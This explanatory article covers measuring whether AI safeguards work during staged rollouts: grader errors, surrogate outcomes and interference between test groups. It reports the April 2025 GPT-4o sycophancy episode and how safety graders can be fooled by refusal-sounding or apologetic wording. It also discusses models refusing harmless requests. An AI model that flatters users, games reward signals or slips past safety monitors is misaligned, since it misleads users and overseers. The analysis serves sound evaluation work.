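*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can give only safe answers in a small beta test and then reveal dangerous information once it is processing billions of requests. If a behaviour has a 1 in 100 million chance per request, a trial of a million requests will miss it 99% of the time, while a billion requests will produce about ten cases. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which replays recorded conversations, also loses resolution when events are rare enough.

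Jones and colleagues sample many answers to each request in a small set, which lets them estimate each request's probability of producing the harmful behaviour, even if its first answer was safe. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and find that among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to make forecasts for a much larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

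A developer could run the same calculation with a safeguard on and off. But the simulated attackers in these tests did not adapt, and the method assumes that requests after launch will resemble those in the sample. If a 1% step happens to include no determined attackers, the sample will contain none of their requests.

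## Which outcomes show that a safeguard works?

More traffic gives a more precise estimate of a safeguard's effect, but only on the outcome the experiment measures. In the self-harm example, the company counts accounts that received a reply breaking its rules, although it wants to know whether fewer people hurt themselves. It could measure outcomes ranging from a classifier's flags, which are easy to count, to the harm itself. A safeguard can change any of the easier counts without reducing harm.

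| What the developer counts | How a safeguard can change the count without reducing harm |
|---|---|
| Flags from a classifier | A lower threshold produces more flags on the same conversations. |
| Refusals | The model declines more harmless requests, or users rephrase a refused request and get the answer on the second try. |
| Replies that a grader labels harmful | The replies sound more cautious but contain the same harmful content, and the grader misses it. |
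| User reports and ratings | A new warning reminds people to complain, or a more flattering model gives them less wish to. |
| Known cases of harm in the world | Users take the same request to another company's product, so the developer never hears what happened. |

The events counted lower in the table are closer to real harm, but they are rarer, take longer to appear and are harder to connect to a particular reply. A company seldom learns what someone did after closing the chat. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for people who had acted on distorted advice, but could recognise such cases only when the user mentioned them in the same conversation. For most safeguards, graded replies are therefore the closest practical measure of harm.

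### Why a safeguard's own flags can't be its outcome

Any output classifier looks perfect if a developer uses its own flags to measure the harm that remains. Suppose the control group receives 100 harmful replies, of which classifier A would catch 80 and classifier B only 10. Each classifier blocks every reply it flags, so running it again on the replies that reached users will find nothing, and both classifiers will appear to have removed all the harm.

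An input classifier's flags are also a flawed outcome measure, because they count what users ask for, which the safeguard doesn't directly change. If flags later fall in the treatment group, people may have given up or learned to word their requests differently.

A separate grader trained on the same data as the classifier has a milder version of this problem. Suppose the grader catches all 80 harmful replies that classifier A would block, but only half of the other 20. It then counts 90 harmful replies in the control group and 10 in the treatment group, a fall of 89% when the true fall is 80%.

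### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a behaviour known as sycophancy. The update wasn't a safeguard, but OpenAI had tested it on live users first, and the results favoured releasing it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that updates went through at the time. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Internal experts also talked to each new model, which they called a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The most capable models also went through tests for severe risks, such as help with bioweapons, and through red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful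 behaviour. The final check was an A/B test on a small number of users, which compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of usage.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

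OpenAI's automated tests of the ChatGPT model generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user.

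The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but that some testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI decided to launch HH because of positive signals from users. VentureBeat reported that the company had also introduced an earlier GPT-4o update as one that its experiments showed users "tend to prefer". The rollout of HH began on April 24 and finished the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users complained right away. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

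By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said that none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and that the A/B test had no signal that would have revealed it in enough detail. The company promised to add sycophancy evaluations, to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good, and to try some updates first on volunteers.

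### What the case shows about A/B testing

The case is weak evidence against A/B testing. The test measured whether users liked HH and came back more often, and the result may well have been correct. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't show that the average user disliked the model. OpenAI's mistake was to treat approval as evidence of quality without measuring the behaviour that went wrong, so a larger test would only have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

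The same test could probably have caught the problem if it had measured a better outcome, because flattery is common. If the share of sycophantic replies had doubled from 5% to 10%, graders could have detected the increase with 80% power by labeling fewer than 500 conversations per group.

The test would still have had two other weaknesses. First, OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to help evaluate it, and a model trained to earn approval will tend to earn more of it even if its answers don't improve. Second, an A/B test measures only the difference between two versions. GG, the version that OpenAI restored, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. If GG was the control, even a perfect measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much worse HH was than a model that was already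 too sycophantic.

One bad launch doesn't prove that testers' impressions should usually outweigh the data, because OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that slightly odd models are common and that it is hard to say what is wrong with them, so researchers naturally trust what they can measure. He attributes the failure to a missing measurement and rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose.

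### When users like what may harm them

Approval ratings can also be misleading in less obvious cases. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. They flagged those in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or writing all of a user's messages to a romantic partner. These conversations, and those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief, received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users had acted on the assistant's words or judgments, often with signs of regret.

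These data are observational. The people who leave ratings are not typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The study therefore doesn't show that making a reply safer lowers its rating, but it suggests that ratings mainly reflect the harms users notice. Someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory has no reason to complain. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the request and rates the answer. This is a reason for safeguard experiments to have someone other than the user label the replies.

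A safeguard that works can look bad on usage metrics. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and that psychiatrists who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Shortly before OpenAI was due to retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, Fortune (2026) described similar complaints, partly about the newer model's extra guardrails. A change like this could lose an A/B test judged on daily return because of the behaviour that makes it safer.

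More use isn't necessarily better for people, either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and people who were already struggling may have chatted more.

Some engagement measures also undo the randomization. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta tests the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, typically for a week with 10% of traffic in each group. One of the two main outcomes, engagement depth, is average engagement among users who engaged at all. Suppose that with the old version, half the users chat for ten minutes and half for two, an average of six. If the new version drives away the two-minute users, the average rises to ten, although nobody chats for longer.

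Meta also reports engagement breadth, which would fall in this case and reveal the problem. The number of harmful replies per active user can be distorted in the same way, because a safeguard can change who stays active. Dividing by all assigned accounts, including inactive ones, avoids this.

### How grader errors distort the result

Having someone other than the user label the replies avoids these problems, but at the scale of a rollout the grader is usually another AI model, and it makes mistakes. Let θ be the true share of conversations that are harmful. The grader's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of harmful conversations that it labels harmful. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of harmless conversations that it labels harmless. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the measured share, m, is then

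m = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Suppose a safeguard halves the true rate of harm, from 10 to 5 per 100,000 conversations. The grader catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 harmless ones. In the control group, it flags 9 real cases and 10 false positives, or 19 per 100,000. In the treatment group, it flags 4.5 real cases and 10 false positives, or 14.5 per 100,000. The measured rate therefore falls by 24% instead of 50%, even though the grader correctly classifies 99.99% of harmless conversations.

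The absolute difference is less distorted, shrinking only from 5 to 4.5 per 100,000. But the false positives add noise, so by the formula in the previous section the experiment needs about 1.3 million conversations per group instead of 471,000.

If the grader makes errors at the same rates in both groups, those errors can make a real effect look smaller but can't create a false one. A safeguard that changes how the model writes is a more serious problem, because it may change the grader's error rates in the treatment group alone.

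| What happens in the treatment group | Measured in control, per 100,000 | Measured in treatment, per 100,000 | Measured change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm halves, grader's errors stay the same | 19 | 14.5 | −24% | −50% |
| Harm stays the same, false positives fall from 10 to 5.5 | 19 | 14.5 | −24% | 0 |
| Harm halves, false positives rise from 10 to 15 | 19 | 19.5 | +3% | −50% |

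The cases in the first two rows produce identical data. The second row could happen if the new version adds a reassuring sentence to harmless replies that the grader used to flag. The third row could happen if the new version discusses suicide more openly and helpfully, and the grader wrongly flags those replies as harmful.

Graders do respond to style in this way. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of a model's output could raise a safety grader's false negative rate, the share of harmful replies it misses, by up to 24 percentage points. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that adding a sentence of refusal to a harmful reply could make safety classifiers label it harmless. They traced this to training data in which nearly every reply containing a refusal was labeled harmless. Classifiers trained on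 a wider variety of safe replies were much less affected. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an earlier finding that an apologetic opening alone shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. Refusal training can produce this kind of wording, so a grader may rate the trained model's replies as safer because they sound safe.

AI graders' errors can be large enough to reverse a result. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used two AI graders to compare two models' answers to biology exam questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the graders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Both graders were much worse at judging the first model's answers than the second's. The same problem could arise in a rollout that compares replies in two different styles, although judging safety is a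 different task from grading exam answers.

### Correcting the measurement

A formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, reverses the grader's errors:

θ = (m + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, the correction turns 19 back into 10 and 14.5 back into 5, provided the developer knows q₀ and q₁. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates them from a validation set, a sample of conversations that both people and the grader have labelled. The paper's confidence interval includes the uncertainty from both the validation set and the main data. The correction still works if harm is more common in the validation set than in live traffic, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both.

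In Fiedler's biology test, where that condition failed, applying one shared correction to both models made the error worse, putting the first model 33 and 22 points behind. A different method, which used separate human labels for each model, got the direction right but overstated the lead at 13 to 15 points. A developer should therefore validate the grader separately in the treatment and control groups, which roughly doubles the labelling.

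Rare harms pose a harder problem. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels narrow the interval to ten percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for a harm that affects 10 conversations in 100,000. In the example where the harm is about as common as self-harm, people would have to label about a million harmless conversations to estimate the false positive rate with a standard error of 1 per 100,000.

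Having people check only the conversations that the grader flags is much cheaper. With a million conversations per group, the grader flags 190 in the control group and 145 in the treatment group. Reviewers read all 335 and reject the false positives, leaving 90 and 45 real cases, the correct 50% fall. The difference between the groups also rises from about 2.5 standard errors to 3.9, with no extra traffic.

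The grader also misses some harmful conversations. If it misses the same share in both groups, the measured percentage drop in harm is still correct. Harm is too rare to check this by reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations. Even if reviewers read 3,000 and find nothing harmful, the rule of three puts the upper limit on missed harm at 100 per 100,000, ten times the total rate of harm. A more practical check is to take known harmful replies, rewrite them in the new version's style without changing their content, and see whether the grader still catches them.

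For common outcomes such as sycophancy, none of this is necessary. People can label a random sample from each group directly.

Reviewers should not know which group a conversation came from. The developer can mix the two groups, remove version labels and hide any helpline banner. The writing style may still reveal the group, so it also helps if the developer asks reviewers to guess the group and reports how often they were right.

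The grader should be independent of the safeguard, with different training data and, if possible, a different underlying model. Using several graders helps, but *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that apologetic wording and the order of the replies still influenced its best panel. The grader must also apply the developer's definition of harm. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI graders and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their built-in one. Writing the developer's definition into the grader's instructions may therefore not be enough.

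### Surrogate outcomes

Even perfectly graded replies are a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for the one that matters. A surrogate works only if the safeguard's effect on it predicts the safeguard's effect on the real outcome. A correlation between the two outcomes isn't enough. In the weapons precursor example discussed earlier, a classifier that stops only curious people would reduce harmful replies without reducing actual harm.

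Surrogates are most likely to fail when developers optimize for them. Nie and colleagues trained reward models to predict which replies people would find engaging, and used them to improve Meta's chat models. For most versions, one of these reward models rated the new version's replies above the old version's 50–65% of the time, and live engagement rose. For version 12, the figure reached 70.7%, the highest yet, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. A second reward model, tested on conversations from inside the company, rated the new version higher only 43.7% of the time.

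Meta now treats a large gap between the two reward models, or a preference rate above 65%, as a warning. The equivalent for a safeguard is to keep a second measure of harm that nobody uses in training or tuning, and to investigate if the two measures diverge.

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) uses a surrogate to predict the results of live engagement tests for conversational AI, but engagement is itself a poor proxy for welfare. The paper uses these predictions only to choose which candidates to test live, never to approve a launch or judge users' welfare. Even this limited use could screen out versions that would have helped people, and no one can tell how often that happens because the method was checked only against completed experiments.

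The best way to validate a surrogate is to check whether, in past experiments that measured both outcomes, larger effects on the surrogate went with larger effects on the real outcome. For severe harms, developers will rarely have enough cases to do this. They then have to argue from how the safeguard works that an effect on the surrogate carries over to the real outcome, because the experiment itself supports only a claim about the surrogate.

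### Novelty effects

The first weeks of a rollout may not be typical. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a trial of nutrition chatbots, messages per user fell steadily in every group. Comparison with a concurrent control group removes a decline that both groups share, but not users' reactions to the change itself. Users may try to trigger a new block message out of curiosity, which makes misuse look worse for a few days. People may also notice a helpline banner at first and later ignore it.

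In its first statement on GPT-4o, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and Meta's one-week tests also measure only short-term effects. A developer can report the effect separately for each week since an account joined the experiment, and can keep a holdout to see whether the effect lasts. If the effect is still shrinking when the test ends, the average over the whole test overstates the safeguard's later effect.

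### Measuring harm and needless refusals together

A fall in harm means little without a measure of needless refusals, because a model that refuses every request produces no harmful replies. Needless refusals push ordinary users to rephrase or leave. When harm is rare, even an accurate classifier blocks more harmless conversations than harmful ones. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of a harm that affects 10 conversations in 100,000, and wrongly blocks 1 harmless conversation in 1,000. In a million conversations, it stops 80 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. The developer needs both numbers to judge whether that is worthwhile, and the answer depends on how bad the harm is.

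The two measures should come from the same live experiment. Nie and colleagues tracked needless refusals across 15 versions, and the rate on prompts taken from user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%. But AI graders produced these figures on prepared sets of prompts, while the main measure of success reported for the live tests was engagement. Because users' prompts change over time, a version that rarely refuses prompts in a prepared set can still refuse often in live use.

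A simple rule is to require evidence that the safeguard reduces harm and that it doesn't cause too many needless refusals. The confidence interval for the change in harm must lie entirely below zero, and the interval for the rise in needless refusals must lie entirely below a limit chosen beforehand, such as 1 extra refusal per 1,000 conversations. An inconclusive result on refusals then counts against the safeguard. Without the second condition, researchers running a small test could miss a large rise in refusals and report no significant difference.

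### Fixing the main outcome in advance

A developer that measures many outcomes is likely to find an apparent benefit by chance. If it tests a useless safeguard on 20 independent outcomes, each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Lambert estimates that a model release at OpenAI involves hundreds of signals. The usual protection is to name one main outcome before the first step of the rollout and treat the others as supporting evidence.

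The plan should specify the unit, time period and grader for each outcome, because "harmful replies on self-harm" could mean the share of messages, conversations or accounts, over a day or a month, as judged by any of several graders. It should also fix the grader's version, the correction method and the limit on needless refusals. Fiedler's checklist for graded evaluations adds that developers should report the grader's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, and should not pick whichever correction gives the most favourable answer. If the grader has to change during the rollout, the developer can run the new version on stored conversations from both groups, so that one standard applies throughout.

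Open-ended testing and trials with volunteers can help find harms that nobody thought to include in the plan, although volunteers can't provide a fair estimate of an effect. OpenAI has promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch, and that promise needs as much advance detail as a statistical test, including who can raise a concern and what evidence would settle it. Once testers have described a new harm, the developer can define it, have graders label stored conversations from both groups for it, and make it the main outcome of the next experiment.

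## What happens when one user's safeguard affects other users?

A developer can measure the right outcome accurately and still misjudge a safeguard if the treatment and control groups affect each other. Someone in the control group may find a prompt that gets past both versions and post it online, or alerts from the treatment group may take up the time of reviewers who also serve the control group. With such interference, the difference in means still describes how the two groups fared during the test, but it no longer predicts the full-deployment effect, which is the total harm that giving everyone the safeguard would prevent.

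### How interference arises in an AI service

| Channel | Example | Likely error in the measured benefit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to third parties | A control account writes a scam message to someone in the treatment group. | Too small, if the developer counts victims | Reasoned from the design; well known in vaccine trials |
| Shared prompts | A user posts a prompt that gets past the safeguard. | Either direction | Reasoned from the design |
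| Shared reviewers | Treatment alerts take reviewers' time away from control accounts. | Too large | Reasoned for AI; health trials offer a partial parallel |
| Shared training data | One classifier learns from both groups' conversations. | Often too small | Documented in advertising and recommendation systems |
| Interacting agents | A protected agent refuses to pass a malicious instruction to an unprotected one. | Too small if protection spreads, too large if the groups compete | Reasoned for agents; competition documented in online marketplaces |

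When misuse harms third parties, the error depends on whether the developer compares victims or the accounts that harm them. Suppose a safeguard stops an assistant from writing scam messages, and scammers choose their victims at random. At the 50% step, scammers with treatment accounts send nothing, so people in both groups receive half as many messages as before. A developer that compares victims in the two groups will find no difference and conclude that the safeguard does nothing. It can avoid this mistake by comparing how many scam messages the accounts in each group wrote. Vaccine researchers face the same problem because a vaccinated person also protects unvaccinated contacts. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* notes that the usual assumption of no interference generally fails for infectious diseases.

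Shared prompts can bias the result in either direction. If control users discover and share prompts that also work on the new version, harm rises in the treatment group and the test understates the benefit. But at full deployment, twice as many people have a reason to look for ways around the new classifier as at the 50% step. They will probably find more, in which case the test overstates the benefit. Attackers who deliberately move between groups also bias the result.

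The evidence on shared training data comes from systems that choose advertisements and recommendations. These systems learn from their own logs, and a test usually pools the logs from both groups. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) shows that the resulting model differs from one trained on either group's data alone, so neither group's results match what would happen if all users had the same version. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers confirmed this bias in data from a large recommendation platform, and warns that it can lead a company to discard the better model.

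Something similar could happen with a safety classifier. If the treatment version leads users to try new kinds of misuse, and the developer retrains both versions on the pooled conversations, the control version also learns to catch them, which shrinks the gap between the groups.

Training each version only on its own group's data removes this link but gives each version less data to learn from, and *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that full isolation is often infeasible. As a compromise, Oh and colleagues let the treatment model on a live advertising platform learn from a control record only if both models would have ranked the advertisement and bid for it similarly. This kept the results closer to those of an interference-free reference model than either full sharing or full separation did, although the best cut-off for similarity depended on the setting.

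### Why a 50% test can miss the full-deployment effect

Until now, Y(1) and Y(0) have depended only on an account's own assignment. With interference, the outcome Yᵢ of account i depends on the whole list of assignments. For N accounts, the average full-deployment effect is

(1/N) × Σᵢ [ Yᵢ(1, 1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, 0, …, 0) ]

where the first list gives everyone the safeguard and the second gives it to nobody. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, call this average the total treatment effect. At the 50% step, the developer observes neither of the two worlds it compares.

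A hypothetical safeguard checks the messages AI agents exchange while doing tasks for their users. Each agent deals with another chosen at random. Harm affects 100 accounts per 100,000 if neither agent in a pair has the check, 90 if one has it, and 40 if both do.

| Share of accounts with the check | Harm with the check, per 100,000 | Harm without it | Difference in means | Average over all accounts |
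|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 25% | 77.5 | 97.5 | −20 | 92.5 |
| 50% | 65 | 95 | −30 | 80 |
| 100% | 40 | – | – | 40 |

Full deployment prevents 60 cases per 100,000, but the 50% test shows a benefit of only 30, mainly because half of the agents that treatment accounts deal with still lack the check. Control accounts also gain a little from the check, because some of the agents they deal with have it.

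#### When reviewers' time moves from one group to the other

A shared team of reviewers can produce the opposite error. Suppose two million accounts generate 2,000 urgent cases a week, and human reviewers can reach 1,000 of them in time to prevent harm. Before the rollout, each half of the accounts has 1,000 cases, and reviewers reach 500 in each half. The developer then gives one half a new monitor that marks its cases as more urgent, and reviewers now reach 800 cases in the treatment half and 200 in the control half.

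| | Harmful outcomes with the monitor | Harmful outcomes without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the monitor | – | 1,000 among 2 million accounts | 1,000 |
| Half the accounts have it | 200 among 1 million | 800 among 1 million | 1,000 |
| Everyone has it | 1,000 among 2 million | – | 1,000 |

The test shows a 75% reduction in harm, from 800 to 200, but the true effect is zero because the monitor only changes whose cases the reviewers handle first. A larger test would estimate the same wrong figure more precisely.

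Giving each group its own half of the review team fixes this, since reviewers would again reach 500 cases in each group. However, separate teams are less efficient. Under the square-root staffing rule from queueing theory, a team needs enough people for the average workload, plus a margin proportional to the square root of that workload. If the workload occupies 100 reviewers and the margin equals its square root, a single team needs 110 people, while two teams that split the work need about 114 in total.

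Even if control accounts never use the reviewers, treatment accounts compete with each other for them. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of congestion in health programmes. One of them, Keheala, supports tuberculosis patients in Kenya. Its staff contact patients who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. A trial found a large benefit, but later analysis showed that staff were not always available when patients became eligible for help.

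In Boutilier and colleagues' model, adding patients without adding staff has little effect at first. Beyond a certain number of patients, queues form and the average benefit falls. Statistical power rises at first and then falls, so a larger trial can be less likely to detect an effect. A monitor that works well at the 1% step could therefore be much less effective at full deployment if the review team stays the same size. Boutilier and colleagues recommend reporting a trial's results together with how quickly participants received the service. For a monitor, that would mean reporting reviewers' response times at every step.

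#### When interference leaves the launch decision intact

Interference can bias the estimate of a change's effect without making a useless change more likely to pass the test. *When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a platform on which customers book from a limited supply of listings. If a change moves the chance of booking in the same direction however many listings are left, an ordinary significance test keeps its intended false positive rate. Intuitively, if such a change has no overall effect, it has no effect on any customer, so no effect can spill over to others.

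This result may not carry over to safeguards. In the review queue example, the monitor helps every account that has it at the expense of accounts that don't, and the total stays the same. Before relying on the ordinary test, a developer should therefore ask whether the safeguard prevents harm or mainly redistributes a scarce resource.

### Randomizing whole clusters

If users mostly affect people close to them, a developer can assign each cluster of users, such as a company or a school, to a single version, so that everyone in the cluster has the safeguard or no one does. Most of the people a user deals with are then in the same group as that user, as they would be if the safeguard were deployed to everyone or to no one.

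Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) measured how much interference between listings changed the result of an Airbnb experiment in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*. From March 16 to 21, 2019, Airbnb raised guest fees on some listings (the treatment group) and lowered them on others (the control group). Guests who see a higher price on one listing can book a competing one, so some of the bookings lost by the treatment group go to the control group. The difference between the groups counts these bookings twice, as a loss for one and a gain for the other.

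The researchers grouped 2,602,782 listings into clusters of up to 1,000, based on which listings guests viewed in the same search session. They then ran two experiments at the same time. In a random quarter of the clusters, they assigned fees to each listing individually. In the rest, they gave every listing in a cluster the same assignment.

Assigning individual listings gave an estimated loss of 0.345 bookings per listing, while assigning clusters gave 0.277. The difference, 0.068, is 19.76% of the first estimate, with a margin of error of 9.06 percentage points. This difference is a lower bound on the bias, because guests also compare listings in different clusters. The result concerns prices in a marketplace, so it is little help in estimating the bias for an AI safeguard. But it shows that the bias can be large enough to matter on a real platform, and that a company can measure it by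 running both designs at once.

Clusters cost statistical power. The clustered experiment had three times as many listings as the other, yet its standard error was only slightly smaller (0.012 against 0.013). For equal precision, it would have needed roughly two and a half times as many listings. With clusters of equal size m, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. For organizations of 1,000 accounts, a correlation of 0.001 doubles the sample, and a correlation of 0.01 multiplies it by 11. A test that needs 4.7 million independent units per group would then need about 52 million.

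Clusters also help only with interference that mostly stays inside them. Assigning whole companies to one group or the other would keep colleagues from sharing accounts across groups, but a prompt posted on a public forum can reach every company. A single review queue or a classifier trained on everyone's data connects all the clusters, so the developer would have to split the queue or classifier too.

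### Varying the treated share between clusters

Hudgens and Halloran proposed a two-stage design in 2008 that measures spillovers directly. The experimenter first randomizes what share of each cluster gets the treatment, and then which individuals get it. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) points out that this design reduces to ordinary randomization within clusters if every cluster has the same share, and to cluster randomization if the only shares are 0% and 100%.

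Suppose a developer tests the agent check in organizations whose agents deal only with each other, and assigns each organization a share of 0%, 50% or 100%. The harm rates would match the earlier table, and the developer could calculate four effects at the 50% share:

- The direct effect compares accounts with and without the check in the same organizations: 65 − 95 = −30.
- The indirect effect compares accounts without the check in 50% organizations with accounts in 0% organizations: 95 − 100 = −5.
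- The total effect compares accounts with the check in 50% organizations with accounts in 0% organizations: 65 − 100 = −35.
- The overall effect compares everyone in the two kinds of organization: 80 − 100 = −20.

The full-deployment effect, −60, comes from comparing the 100% and 0% organizations. A developer that only wants this number can leave out the 50% group. Including that group helps the developer learn who benefits and predict what would happen if some users never adopted the check.

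*Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) shows that varying the share of users treated in each group reveals how spillovers grow with that share, but reduces the power to detect the average effect of treatment. Power is already low for rare harms, so a developer studying them could probably test only two or three different shares.

The main assumption, called partial interference, is that people affect others in their own cluster but nobody outside it. This is plausible for villages in a vaccine trial but harder to defend for users of a global chatbot. It may nearly hold for a tool that runs only inside a company's own systems.

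### Switching the whole system on and off

A switchback experiment randomly assigns time periods, instead of people, to have the safeguard or not. In each hour, day or week, either everyone has it or nobody does. This suits the shared review queue because on days when the monitor is on, it marks every account's cases as urgent. No account gains priority over another, so the experiment correctly shows no effect.

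A switchback experiment has few units to compare. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) identifies large variance as a main difficulty, because precision depends on the number of assignments. Four weeks of daily assignments provide only 28 units, even if the product has a billion users. If the daily rate of harm varies by 10% for unrelated reasons, the difference between 14 days on and 14 days off has a standard error of about 3.8%. The smallest reduction the experiment could reliably detect is then around 11%, before allowing for the extra noise from rare events.

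The other difficulty is carryover, in which one period affects the next. A backlog of cases from Monday takes up reviewers' time on Tuesday. A user who gets a refusal one day may try again the next, and a classifier trained on one day's data is still shaped by that data in later periods. Longer periods reduce carryover but leave fewer periods to compare.

Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculate this trade-off for systems in which the influence of the past fades at a steady rate. Without carryover, the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2), where T is the length of the experiment, so running it four times as long halves the error. With carryover, a standard switchback's error shrinks only as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as long. Discarding data from a burn-in period just after each switch brings the rate back close to T^(−1/2).

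A burn-in of a few hours could work for a review queue that clears overnight, but not for a jailbreak that users discover while the safeguard is off and keep using for months. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises against switchbacks where carryover is large, switching is costly or the system changes quickly. Holtz and colleagues add that switchbacks give users an inconsistent product, which would be especially noticeable if a helpline banner came and went from day to day.

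### Detecting interference as the rollout widens

Clusters and switchbacks have to be planned in advance, but an ordinary staged rollout already varies the share of people with the safeguard, and this variation can reveal interference without any additional design. If users don't affect each other and nothing else changes the effect, the difference in means should vary only by chance from one step to the next.

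In *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation*, Han, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a new LinkedIn feature that improved the information advertisers use to target members. Early in the rollout, the few members with improved information were easier to target, so they saw more advertisements than the control group. As more members received the feature, they competed for advertising budgets that had hardly grown, and the gap between the groups shrank.

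The test that LinkedIn uses to check for this works as follows:

1. Take accounts that were in the treatment group at two successive steps, and match each with an account that was in the control group at both.
2. For each pair, calculate the gap between the two outcomes at each step.
3. Average the gaps at each step and record how much the average changed.
4. For each pair, randomly decide whether to swap its two gaps, then recalculate the change. Repeat this many times, for example 200.
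5. Count how often the shuffled data give a change at least as large as the real one. With B shuffles, the p-value is one plus this count, divided by B + 1.

LinkedIn runs the test after the 25% step, using data from the 10% and 25% steps. A separate system splits the advertising market in half so that the groups can't compete for the same budgets, but it runs only one experiment at a time, and teams wait weeks to use it. Experiments with the strongest evidence of interference get priority.

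The test assumes that everyone's outcome changes by the same amount over time, which is doubtful for harm. Suppose a safeguard always removes 30% of harm, and the underlying rate doubles from 300 to 600 per million accounts. The gap between accounts with and without the safeguard then grows from 90 to 180 per million, even with no interference. A safeguard that changes between steps, or whose novelty wears off, could also cause a false positive.

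Han and colleagues offer a second test that doesn't need this assumption. It checks whether changes in an account's outcome follow changes in its exposure to others, such as the share of its contacts that have the safeguard. The developer has to guess which accounts affect each other. A wrong guess makes the test less likely to detect interference, but it doesn't cause false alarms.

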